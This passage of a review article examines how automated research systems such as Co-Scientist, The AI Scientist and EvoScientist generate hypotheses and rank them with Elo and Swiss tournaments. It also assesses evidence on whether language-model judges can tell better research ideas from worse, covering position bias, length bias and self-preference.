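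Xu and colleagues also proposed a quicker way to add a new entry to an existing ranking. It resembles a binary search, in which the new entry is compared with one near the middle, then with one higher or lower depending on the result. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 takes seven comparisons instead of 99. Each of their comparisons covers a whole set of instructions, so one mistaken verdict has little effect. If a hypothesis is judged on single matches, however, a mistaken loss in the first could place it in the wrong half of the ranking.

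### How Co-Scientist schedules its matches

Co-Scientist's tournament has no fixed rounds, because new hypotheses keep arriving during a run. The Ranking agent pairs similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and top-ranked ones. It uses simulated debates only for the top-ranked hypotheses and single-turn comparisons for the rest.

Giving newcomers priority for matches addresses a weakness of Elo, which can take many matches to rate a new hypothesis accurately. Suppose a new hypothesis is as good as the leaders, who are rated 1400, and wins half of its matches against them. It starts at 1200 and, if K is 32, gains an average of about eight points in its first match. If the leaders stay at 1400, it needs about 16 matches to close half of the gap. Without extra matches, an excellent hypothesis from late in the run could finish below a weaker one that entered earlier.

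Scheduling more matches for the leaders devotes computation to the hypotheses likely to include the final choice, but it makes the other ratings less reliable. A hypothesis that the judge prefers 70% of the time has a 9% chance of losing both of its first two matches. If low-rated hypotheses rarely play, it may get few chances to raise its rating. The leaders play more often, so later matches can reveal that an early win was lucky.

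The difference in match format could add to this problem. Gottweis and colleagues report that the debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison and reduced position bias. If single-turn verdicts are less accurate, a strong hypothesis must get through the less accurate matches before it can qualify for debates. The standard Elo formula gives both formats the same weight, although a system could use a smaller K for single-turn matches.

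Pairing similar hypotheses may tend to match hypotheses of similar quality, since Gottweis and colleagues found that the Proximity agent's similarity scores correlate strongly with differences in quality scores. Matches between equally good hypotheses are the most informative for a Bradley–Terry fit, because a result that the ratings already predict adds little. But GPT-4-Turbo was also least consistent in close matches, so the tournament needs several results to separate similar hypotheses and should give little weight to any single result.

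Pairing similar hypotheses can also split the pool into separate groups. Suppose ten weak hypotheses about one ALS mechanism play only each other, as do ten strong ones about another. Points can't move between the groups, so both keep an average rating of 1200, and the best weak hypothesis may be rated as highly as the best strong one. Co-Scientist makes matches between similar hypotheses more likely but doesn't require them, so some matches will connect the groups. The fewer connecting matches there are, the less useful the ratings are for judging which mechanism is more promising.

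According to Google Cloud's documentation, the Proximity agent removes duplicates. This keeps the system from using matches on rewordings of one idea and from giving the scientist a list that repeats the same idea.

### Why ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the starting value of 1200 is a convention, and adding 300 points to every rating in a tournament would not change its predictions. A hypothesis rated 1400 in an ALS tournament should beat one rated 1200 in the same tournament about 76% of the time. That 1400 can't be compared directly with a 1400 from a leukaemia tournament, because the second rating is relative to a different set of hypotheses, which may be much better or much worse.

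Tournaments can also differ in their K, judge or criteria, and hypotheses that have played more matches have had more chances to move away from the starting rating of 1200. To compare two hypotheses from different tournaments, a system can enter both in the same tournament or connect the tournaments through shared reference hypotheses, using the same judge and criteria.

The problem also arises within a single run if the pool changes. Each new hypothesis starts with 1200 points, and a weak one loses some of them to its opponents. A leader's rating can therefore rise when weaker hypotheses join, even if the leader itself hasn't changed. This is one reason to be cautious about curves that show Elo ratings rising over a run.

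### How much selection can gain

Even a perfectly run tournament can only recover the judge's opinion. The first section's formula for the gain from selection follows from a short argument. Measure each idea's true quality and the judge's score in standard deviations from their averages, and call them Q and J. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

Q = ρ · J + √(1 − ρ²) · ε,

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of J. It stands for everything about the idea's quality that the judge's score doesn't capture. The system keeps the idea with the highest J, which on average is m(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Choosing by J doesn't favour high or low values of ε, so its average stays at zero. The expected quality of the chosen idea is therefore

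ρ · m(N)

standard deviations above the average idea.

A judge with a correlation of 0.8 who chooses from 5 ideas gains 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93 standard deviations. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 who chooses from 100 gains 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75, and would need about 600 ideas to gain as much as the first judge. Yu and colleagues tested model judges with correlations just under 0.4, which is closer to the weaker judge.

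Repeated comparisons can raise the correlation between judgments and quality, but only up to a limit, because averaging reduces random noise but cannot correct a preference that the judge repeats in every match. Suppose that a judge's average opinion over endless repetitions has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and that half of the variation in any single judgment is random noise. One judgment per idea then has a correlation of about 0.35 with quality. Averaging seven independent judgments raises this to 0.47, and averaging 99 raises it to almost 0.50. Choosing the top-rated of 20 ideas would give an expected gain in quality of 0.66, 0.87 and 0.93 standard deviations respectively. Most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions, which is why a Swiss tournament can be a better use of computation than a round robin.

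The formula also assumes the ideas are independent draws. If half of the variance in quality is common to every idea in a run, perhaps because they all rest on the same mistaken premise, selection can only act on the other half. The gain then falls by about 29%, provided the judge's correlation with the remaining differences stays at ρ.

The assumption of a joint normal distribution may also be wrong for the best ideas, which matter most. A judge may easily reject incoherent ideas but struggle to tell good ideas from excellent ones, and an overall correlation would then overstate its skill at the top. Quality may also have a long tail, with a few ideas worth far more than the rest. Selection could then be extremely valuable if the judge recognises those ideas, or nearly worthless if it mistakes them for errors.

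Revision can also change the correlation. If rewriting makes hypotheses more persuasive without making them better, a correlation measured on first drafts could overstate the correlation among hypotheses that reach the top of the tournament.

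## How automated machine-learning research systems generate and choose ideas

A machine-learning experiment is a computer program, so an automated system can often write and run it without a laboratory. Such systems therefore have more ways to choose between candidates than Co-Scientist does. They can judge ideas by their written descriptions, compare experiments by their results, or finish several papers and keep the best. Choosing at a later stage gives them better evidence but requires more computation for each candidate.

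The earlier formula for the gain from selection illustrates this trade-off. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with quality, picking the top-scoring of 21 written ideas improves quality by about 0.76 standard deviations. Running experiments on three randomly chosen ideas and picking the one with the best result improves it by about as much, if the results have a correlation of 0.9 with quality.

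### From self-scored ideas to a search over experiments

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist in August 2024. The system starts from a small working program, such as code that trains a language model. A model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposes research ideas that build on this program, then scores each idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches the literature and removes ideas that closely resemble published work. It then runs experiments on the remaining ideas and writes up the results as papers.

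Self-scoring takes little compute but adds little independent information, because a model that overrates an idea while writing it will probably overrate it again while scoring it. This matters less when papers cost little to produce, because the system can carry out most of its ideas. Kong and colleagues report that The AI Scientist costs about $15 per paper and that a later system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At that rate, the hard part is choosing which finished papers deserve attention.

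The second version, released in April 2025, uses a tree search to choose among experiments. Each node is a version of the experiment's code and its results. The system repairs versions that fail and branches out from those that work, and a language model picks the best one using the measured results and plots. This gives the model evidence that isn't available when judging written ideas. But all the branches test the same idea, so the search can't show whether another idea would have worked better.

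Sakana AI submitted three papers from this version to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned. People had chosen the three from a larger set of generated papers, so the result reflects human selection as well as the system's own. Workshops are also easier to get into than main conferences, and Kong and colleagues find that fully automated systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of major venues.

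### EvoScientist's idea tree and Elo tournament

EvoScientist, which Lyu and colleagues presented in March 2026, applies tree search to research ideas. It has three agents: a researcher that writes and ranks ideas, an engineer that turns the top-ranked idea into experiments, and an evolution manager that records lessons for later projects. Gemini-2.5-Pro generates the ideas and Claude-4.5-Haiku writes the code.

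For each research goal, the researcher agent retrieves papers from the Semantic Scholar literature database and the two most relevant entries from its memory of earlier projects. It then drafts and reviews ideas in a tree search. Each node holds a draft and its review, and the agent uses the review to write improved versions as new branches. The search produces at most 21 candidates, many of them revisions of one another.

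The system then ranks the candidates in an Elo tournament on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. It saves the top three to its memory and expands only the winner into a full proposal with background, method, experimental plan and expected results.

The engineer agent tests the proposal in four stages: a first implementation (up to 20 attempts), tuning (up to 12), the proposed method itself (up to 12), and ablations (up to 18). It keeps the best-performing code from each stage. The system has already chosen its idea by this point, so the results can only influence its ideas for later goals, through the memory.

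### How the memory records success and failure

The evolution manager adds a summary of the top three ideas to the memory as promising directions, and records a proposal as a failed direction if its experiments go badly. Two of the three promising ideas are never tested in an experiment, so their place in the memory depends on the tournament alone. This can pass a judge's bias on to later ideas, as can the feedback from Co-Scientist's Meta-review agent.

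A proposal fails if the engineer agent can't produce working code within its budget, or if a language model concludes from the results that the method did worse than the baseline. Under the first rule, a good idea can fail because of a programming problem. Only about 22% of attempts to implement the proposed method ran successfully, even after the system had learned from earlier experiments. If attempts were independent, all 12 attempts would fail about 5% of the time, but a method that is difficult to program will tend to fail repeatedly. The system could then learn to avoid ideas that are hard to implement, including some good ones.

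The second rule uses better evidence, since a measured comparison can contradict the tournament ranking. But the comparison is a single test of one implementation, and a promising method may lose to a baseline that earlier researchers have spent years tuning.

### How EvoScientist compares with its rivals

Lyu and colleagues collected 30 research goals from AI researchers, on topics such as low-resource machine translation, and compared EvoScientist's ideas with those of seven other systems. Gemini-3-flash scored each pair of ideas from 1 to 10 on the tournament's four criteria, with the pair presented in both orders. Three annotators with PhDs then judged the comparisons between EvoScientist and four of these systems.

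The second AI Scientist was the closest competitor. These are the results for EvoScientist against it, as percentages of the 30 goals:

| Criterion | Gemini-3-flash: win / tie / lose | Human experts: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 63 / 17 / 20 | 73 / 10 / 17 |
| Feasibility | 53 / 7 / 40 | 50 / 17 / 33 |
| Relevance | 37 / 50 / 13 | 43 / 50 / 7 |
| Clarity | 57 / 23 / 20 | 53 / 20 / 27 |

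Lyu and colleagues mark all the model judge's results as statistically significant, but the feasibility result corresponds to 16 wins and 12 losses. Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large about 57% of the time in an ordinary sign test. The novelty result is much stronger, with 19 wins and 6 losses, and the human experts agreed with it.

The verdicts of the model judge, Gemini-3-flash, matched the experts' in 87% of cases on average. Its 88% agreement on novelty is only weak evidence that it judges well, because the experts preferred EvoScientist in 82.5% of all novelty comparisons, so a judge that always chose EvoScientist would have matched them almost as often. The agreement on relevance is more informative, because the experts called many of those comparisons ties and the model still matched them 84% of the time.

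These results don't isolate the tournament's effect. Lyu and colleagues ran the competing open-source systems with the settings from their original papers or documentation, so differences in the underlying models may explain part of the gap. Their ablations removed the memory but kept the tournament. Gemini-3-flash, again the judge, rated the version without memory below the full version on novelty for 80% of the goals and on feasibility for 83%. Lyu and colleagues credit the tree search and tournament for the gains in relevance and clarity, but they didn't test a version without either one. Comparing the winner with a randomly chosen candidate from the same 21 would show whether the tournament helps.

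EvoScientist also wrote six complete papers for the AI Scientist track of the 2025 International Conference on AI Scientists, using the second AI Scientist's writing module. The track accepted 26 of 82 submissions, including all six, and one of the six won the best paper award. Human reviewers and an AI reviewer assessed the papers, so the results are more independent evidence than the model judge's scores. However, Lyu and colleagues chose the six ideas and didn't submit papers based on lower-ranked ones for comparison, so the acceptances support the pipeline as a whole but don't show whether its ranking helped.

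### VirSci and EvoSci simulate research teams

VirSci (Virtual Scientists) bases its agents on real researchers to make them differ from one another. The agents form a team, discuss a topic, generate ideas, assess how innovative they are, and write a summary. Each agent's prompt describes an anonymised scientist, including their affiliations, research topics, publication and citation counts, and past collaborators. The 156 profiles come from computer-science records that end in 2014, so an agent working on large language models may have the background of a database specialist. The profiles may vary what the model writes without giving it the scientists' expertise.

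*EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) uses the same profiles in a system that also chooses the research problem. A mentor agent starts from a network of scientific concepts taken from Wikipedia and proposes groups of problems that connect the topic with another discipline. A lead researcher and assistants choose one group, read the literature, and generate at least ten short ideas, then keep and expand five. A reviewer agent scores these five for novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement, and suggests improvements.

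EvoSci evolves the concepts behind its ideas. After each round, the system exchanges concepts between groups, adds unfamiliar ones, and drops those that led to poorly reviewed ideas. The remaining concepts shape the problems for the next round, so a single review can influence many related ideas later.

Xiong and colleagues compared EvoSci with VirSci, the first AI Scientist and two other systems on ten topics from The AI Scientist. Each system ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-max in turn and produced ten ideas per topic. Language models scored the ideas using forms modelled on those of the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. With DeepSeek-v3, EvoSci's overall score on the ICLR form averaged 4.90 out of 10, compared with 4.68 for The AI Scientist and 4.50 for VirSci. A 5 on this form means slightly below the acceptance threshold, so all three averages fall below it.

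VirSci's ideas scored 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than The AI Scientist's for novelty with every model, but much lower for feasibility. With DeepSeek-v3, for example, VirSci scored 3.95 for feasibility and The AI Scientist scored 6.85. The AI Scientist therefore had a slightly higher overall ICLR score, although VirSci scored higher on the NeurIPS form when both used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 or Qwen3-max.

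A separate tournament strongly favoured VirSci over The AI Scientist. For each pair of ideas, a language model was told that a leading AI conference had accepted one and rejected the other, although neither had been submitted anywhere, and it had to pick the accepted one. Each idea started with one point and gained another for every win over five rounds. With DeepSeek-v3, VirSci's ideas averaged 3.90 points and The AI Scientist's averaged 2.83, or wins in about 58% and 37% of their matches. EvoSci's ideas won about 64%. The wording of the question may have led the model to favour ambitious ideas and give less weight to feasibility. A system could therefore select different ideas from the same pool depending on whether it uses scores or pairwise comparisons.

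The ablations suggest that choosing the problem matters more than the evolutionary step. With GPT-4o, the mentor's problem-building stage raised the average ICLR score from 4.22 to 4.45. The evolutionary step raised it from 4.334 to 4.364 with the same computational budget. Xiong and colleagues call this gain consistent, but scores rose on five topics and fell on the other five, and one topic accounted for most of the average increase. Scores improved with team size up to five agents, then fell with seven or nine.

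### A Swiss tournament between rounds of search

*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, April 2026) describes a system that runs a tournament within its idea-generation loop. The system starts with a natural language processing paper. A language model reads that paper's references, applies methods of scientific discovery such as forming a hypothesis and deducing its consequences, and writes 15 initial ideas.

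The system then creates two to eight agents with the backgrounds of the paper's authors. In each of three cycles, it plans a new literature search, and the agents use the results to propose ideas and score their own work. The ideas then enter a five-round Swiss tournament with a language model as the judge. The winners and the criticisms recorded during the matches carry over to the next cycle. Unlike Co-Scientist, the system replaces the old ideas with new ones each time, so it cannot return to the original version of an idea if revision makes it worse.

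Chen and Zhang mainly used DeepSeek-V3 to run the system, and also tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. They compared the system with NOVA, which plans its searches with a single agent, and with an earlier idea-generation pipeline by Si and colleagues. All three systems started from the same initial ideas.

An idea counted as novel if its text was not too similar to any of the ten most relevant papers. By this measure, 13.3% of the multi-agent system's ideas were novel, compared with 10.7% of NOVA's and 6.7% of the earlier pipeline's. The two baselines produced only 75 ideas each, so their percentages represent eight and five ideas, and the multi-agent system's lead over NOVA could easily be due to chance.

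The quality measure shows a much larger gap but is hard to interpret. Ideas compete in the same kind of Swiss tournament that the system itself uses, earning one point per win, and the measure counts those that score at least five. The shares were 18.4% for the multi-agent system, 2.6% for NOVA and 1.3% for the earlier pipeline. But only about 3% of entries (one in 32) can win all five matches in a Swiss tournament. If every idea began with one point, as in EvoSci's tournament, four wins would be enough, and about 19% of any pool would reach five. The multi-agent system's figure may therefore reflect the format more than the quality of its ideas. If all the ideas competed in a single pool, the baselines' low shares would still be evidence that their ideas were weaker.

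Chen and Zhang also compared their system's ideas with summaries of papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They first checked that their judge could tell accepted papers from rejected ones, and accepted papers won about 65% of matches between the two. Generated ideas won about 44% of matches against accepted papers and 54% against rejected ones. Chen and Zhang conclude that the generated ideas fall between accepted and rejected papers in quality.

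This comparison favored the generated ideas. It included only those that had won at least three of their five matches, 402 of the 803 from the last round. Chen and Zhang describe this cutoff as a rough standard of academic acceptability, but half the entries in any five-round Swiss tournament win three or more matches. The cutoff therefore removed the ideas that did worst under the same kind of judge. The rejected papers were a random sample, after the removal of 72 whose review scores were above the acceptance threshold. This difference in selection alone could explain the generated ideas' 54% win rate.

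The single-agent ablation tests the planned searches without the team. A single agent using the same searches produced more novel and varied ideas than the full team, but the team's ideas scored higher on the tournament's quality measure. Larger teams produced more ideas, but these were no more novel and overlapped more. The extra agents therefore appear to mainly improve the qualities that the model judge scores.

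Repeated revision can narrow the search. One idea began as a way for several agents to combine their answers according to their confidence, and after two rounds it had become a plan for swarms of disaster-response drones. The third round added causal reasoning and human feedback, and by then 78% of the idea's technical concepts came from the previous version and only 5% from newly retrieved papers. Chen and Zhang also found weaker ideas that sounded convincing but contained basic errors, such as a method that relied on a component its chosen language model doesn't have.

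### The systems side by side

| System | Models | What enters the selection | How the system chooses | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | Ideas based on a starting program | Self-scores and a novelty check | A language-model reviewer, as in the system |
| AI Scientist, second version | Several language models | Versions of an experiment | Experimental results, read by a language model | Human workshop reviewers |
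| EvoScientist | Gemini-2.5-Pro for ideas, Claude-4.5-Haiku for code | Up to 21 ideas | Elo tournament; one idea goes to experiments | Gemini-3-flash, from the same model family, and human experts |
| VirSci | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 or Qwen3-max in the tests by Xiong and colleagues | Ideas from a simulated team | The agents' own assessment of innovation | Language-model reviewers and a tournament |
| EvoSci | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 or Qwen3-max | At least 10 short ideas per round | The team keeps five; reviews guide the next round | Language-model reviewers, as in the system, and a tournament |
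| Chen and Zhang's system | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Qwen3-8B | 15 initial ideas, then new ones from each agent | Swiss tournament after each round | The same kind of Swiss tournament |

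## Whether language-model judges can tell better research ideas from worse ones

A tournament can only be as good as its judge, and in most of the systems described so far, the judge is a language model that reads written proposals. Researchers have tested such judges by comparing their judgments with evidence from outside the system, such as expert reviews, experimental results and later publications. In most of these tests the judges do poorly, although each kind of evidence also has weaknesses.

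### The 2024 study with human reviewers

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from a language-model agent with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing. The ideas were for new ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as factuality and coding. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their origin.

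The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, it collected up to 120 papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. Each prompt contained ten of the retrieved papers, six example ideas and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The agent then removed any idea whose text was too similar to an earlier one (cosine similarity above 0.8), which left only about 200 of the 4,000. New batches contained fewer and fewer original ideas, so generating more would have added little.

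To choose a judge for ranking the remaining proposals, Si and colleagues tested language models on 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, rewritten as project proposals. The models were poor at predicting a paper's review score. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 63.5% and GPT-4o 61.1%.

Si and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge a Swiss tournament of the same 1,200 papers. After one round, the ten highest-ranked papers had an average review score of 6.28, and the ten lowest had 5.72. After five rounds, the averages were 6.42 and 4.69. The extra rounds changed the bottom average much more than the top, which suggests that the judge was better at spotting weak papers than at picking out the best. Si and colleagues chose five rounds because it gave the widest gap on these papers, so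 the gap probably overstates how well the ranker would do on new ones.

The judge did much worse on the ideas in the study itself. Si and colleagues took the quarter of ideas with the highest average review scores and the quarter with the lowest, then checked whether each judge could tell which group an idea belonged to. For comparison, they split the human reviewers in half and measured how well one half's judgments predicted the other's.

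| Judge | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|
| Other human reviewers | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pairwise | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct scores | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, direct scores | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | 45.0% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 43.3% |

Chance is 50%. All five model figures are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a test set of about 60 ideas, so the best judge beat chance by only two ideas. The human reviewers did little better. They disagreed with one another so much that even a perfect judge would often disagree with them, which weakens the result as evidence against the model. By the same measure, reviewers of the ICLR papers agreed more often, 71.9% of the time, probably because they could read about finished experiments.

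Another condition in the study provides better evidence about selection because it used the same pool of generated ideas. Si, the first author, chose 49 ideas by hand from the pool that the tournament had ranked, and only 17 matched the tournament's choices. His selection scored higher on every criterion, with an average overall score of 5.34 out of 10, against 4.85 for the tournament's selection and 4.68 for the human researchers' ideas. If the 17 shared ideas had the same scores in both conditions, the ideas only Si chose averaged about 0.75 points more than those only the tournament chose.

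This suggests that the pool contained better ideas than the tournament found. But one person made the choices, and a standard t-test on the averages for each idea gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between the two selections. The study also didn't test randomly chosen ideas from the pool, so it can't show how much the tournament improved on chance.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but only weakly with feasibility (0.10). A judge that matched these reviewers perfectly would therefore give little weight to whether a project could be done. When researchers carried out the ideas in a later study by Si and colleagues, the human ideas overtook the generated ones on many measures.

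### Predicting which idea will work

Experimental results are a less subjective test of ideas than reviews are. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked judges to predict which of two ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. A pair might contain two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, where the better method is the one that succeeds more often.

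Wen and colleagues built the pairs from papers at leading conferences on NLP, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the research goal, the competing methods and their results from each paper, then wrote a description of each method without the results. Papers often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably, so the descriptions of those methods came from the papers that introduced them. The results for both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different experimental conditions. Wen and colleagues counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as better, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

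This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea from after 1 June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the error rate in repeated samples fell from 11% to 2.5%.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 reached about 52%, even with the best of ten prompts and an agent that searched for related papers. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. After fine-tuning on the 6,000 training pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77%.

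Wen and colleagues misleadingly describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and an answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right idea both times, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. If, for example, GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers for 70% of the pairs, an overall score of 52% would mean that it was right on about 74% of those pairs. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from making the model's answers more consistent.

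The comparison with human experts was much smaller. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 NLP researchers and grouped them by topic, five to a group. The groups' majority votes were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic would have reached 60%, but that figure is too high because these researchers were picked using their results on the same pairs. The system's result is also uncertain, since flipping a coin for each pair would give a score at least that far from 50% about 7% of the time. However, the system had to be right with the ideas presented in both orders, while the experts answered only once.

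Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs from the execution study, each pairing an unpublished idea with the baseline it was meant to beat. It was right on 21. This is the test most like choosing among new ideas, but it is too small to show much by itself.

### What it means if training helps and prompting does not

GPT-4.1 may already have had the knowledge to predict the results and needed training to use it. Wen and colleagues favour this explanation and call the improvement "elicitation". GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training data, so the improvement depended on the underlying model as well as the training pairs.

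But the training may also have taught GPT-4.1 new facts or habits. Six thousand results contain a lot of information about which kinds of method tend to win. Researchers also seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals, so a model could learn to recognise the paper's own proposal and pick it every time. Wen and colleagues tested for the simplest form of this shortcut, picking the newer idea, by comparing the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with its accuracy on pairs where the older one did. The two were similar.

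Under either explanation, the result is discouraging for tournaments that use an unmodified model as their judge. Their prompts, debates and repeated matches change what the model reads and how long it works, but they don't train it on outcomes. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using reasoning it had produced itself, but this version scored only 48%. The model's reasons were apparently not good enough to learn from, and tournament debates rely on the same kind of reasons.

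A trained judge could still replace the unmodified one in a tournament. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at a similar task based on public leaderboard results. The paper suggests using them to shortlist ideas but does not measure how well they would work within an ideation system. Such a judge would also be limited to questions like those it was trained on. Predicting which idea will win on a benchmark is useful once the goal is settled, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether better results on that benchmark are worth pursuing.

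### Later publications and judgments of novelty

Jiang's HindSight study, described earlier, scores ideas by whether they match influential papers from the next 30 months. It compared 100 ideas from a system that reads recent papers with 100 from a plain prompt to the same model. The first group averaged 0.297 and the second 0.119. The model judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost identical overall scores, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the plain prompt's ideas higher for novelty and expected impact.

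Jiang also divided the ideas at the median of each measure. Of the 83 ideas that the judge rated above its median, 23 (28%) also scored high against later papers, compared with 36 (31%) of the other 117. By this measure, choosing the higher-rated ideas would have been no better than choosing at random.

Among the ideas from the system that reads papers, the judge's novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the HindSight score. Jiang concludes that the judge rewards ideas that merely sound new. But part of the correlation may reflect HindSight's bias towards conformity. The system that reads papers may also benefit from writing in the style of the papers it has just read. The judge's overall scores are fairer evidence, and their correlation with HindSight was close to zero (−0.08).

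A more direct test of how well a judge assesses novelty is to compare it with reviewers who rated the same work. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built the benchmark RINoBench from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate scores for novelty. They kept papers on which the reviewers closely agreed and turned them into 1,381 short research ideas, each with a novelty score from 1 to 5. Each judge also received summaries of related work, covering about 25 papers per idea.

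Schopf and Färber measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines a judge's false alarms and misses for each score and weights all five scores equally. The best of seven models, GPT-5, reached 17.2 out of 100. Picking a number from 1 to 5 at random would reach about 18, given how many ideas in the test set had each score. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none correctly identified an idea with a score of 1. GPT-5's answers were off by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that always answered 3 would have been off by 0.86.

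The models' explanations were much better than their scores. They included about 90% of the reviewers' points about what earlier work had already done, and few made-up ones. A scientist who reads a judge's reasons could easily trust its verdict too much.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on RINoBench, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best scored 17.1, and the answers again clustered around 3 and 4. A survey by Kong and colleagues also finds that even frontier models fail to judge novelty reliably.

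A judge that gives almost every idea a 3 or a 4 might still pick the better of two, which is all a tournament requires. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested this in October 2026 with six models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4. They selected top-rated ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers praised their originality and bottom-rated ones whose reviewers disputed it. They also paired the original papers with ideas Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from a single prompt, on the assumption that these were less novel. A computer science professor checked 30 of these pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

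These pairs should be much easier to judge than those in a tournament, where the leading ideas may be close in quality. Yet small changes to the prompt had large effects. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Some of the drop in accuracy comes from ties, which counted as errors.

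The best prompt also depended on the model and the ideas. On pairs of human papers, the same change in wording lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. GPT-5.4 therefore looked like the more reliable judge on human papers, but Claude Opus 4.6 looked more reliable on generated ideas. Co-Scientist and similar systems judge generated ideas almost exclusively.

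Sternlicht and colleagues also used the judges to compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Rewording the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and changed the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A tournament uses the same wording throughout, so its ranking can look stable even when a slightly different prompt would have produced a different winner.

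Giving the judge more information or more time helped little. Related papers improved accuracy by up to 16 points for some models but made no difference or reduced it for others. In one case, a judge dismissed a new combination of two concepts after reading papers that covered each concept separately. Judges usually did as well with low reasoning effort as with high. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited literature search cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and was worse at rating single ideas.

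### Position bias and reversed orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge favors one idea by x because of its content, and favors whichever idea comes first by b. The judge picks the same winner in both orders only if x is greater than b. If x is smaller, each idea wins once and the result is a tie.

Reversing the order therefore prevents position from deciding the match, but the result can still be a tie when the judge barely distinguishes between the ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues called each judge three times in each order, and Claude Opus 4.6 still tied on up to 35% of pairs, depending on the prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied on more than half. With one call per order, the tie rate more than doubled in some cases, so some ties come from random variation rather than position.

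With either Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, comparisons ended in a tie about twice as often when one of the ideas was AI-generated. A tournament can count a tie as half a win for each idea, which is fairer than letting the order of presentation decide the winner. But it then needs more matches to separate the top ideas, and each match has to be judged twice.

### Length, detail and format

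Longer proposals can win because they give the judge more to approve of. Wen and colleagues measured this kind of bias in their fine-tuned system by splitting the test pairs by whether the better idea had a given feature. The system was right 77.9% of the time when the better idea had the more detailed description, and 70.6% when the worse idea did. The gap was larger for ideas with mechanisms tailored to a specific problem (80.6% against 62.0%).

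Some of this preference for detail could be justified, since a more detailed idea may have had more thought put into it. But a revising agent can still win easily by adding detail that doesn't make the idea any more likely to work.

One remedy is to rewrite all ideas in the same format, which can make a contest fairer but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Si and colleagues had a model convert every proposal to one style, and experts could then identify the generated ones only half the time, no better than chance. The generated proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, a difference a shared style would not necessarily remove. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote each idea as a short statement of its purpose and mechanism. This changed the judges' scores on single ideas by between −8.2 and +1.6 points, and they remained just as sensitive to the wording of the question.

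### Self-preference and recusal

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own writing, or writing that resembles it. This could be a serious problem in Co-Scientist, where Gemini writes, revises and judges the hypotheses.

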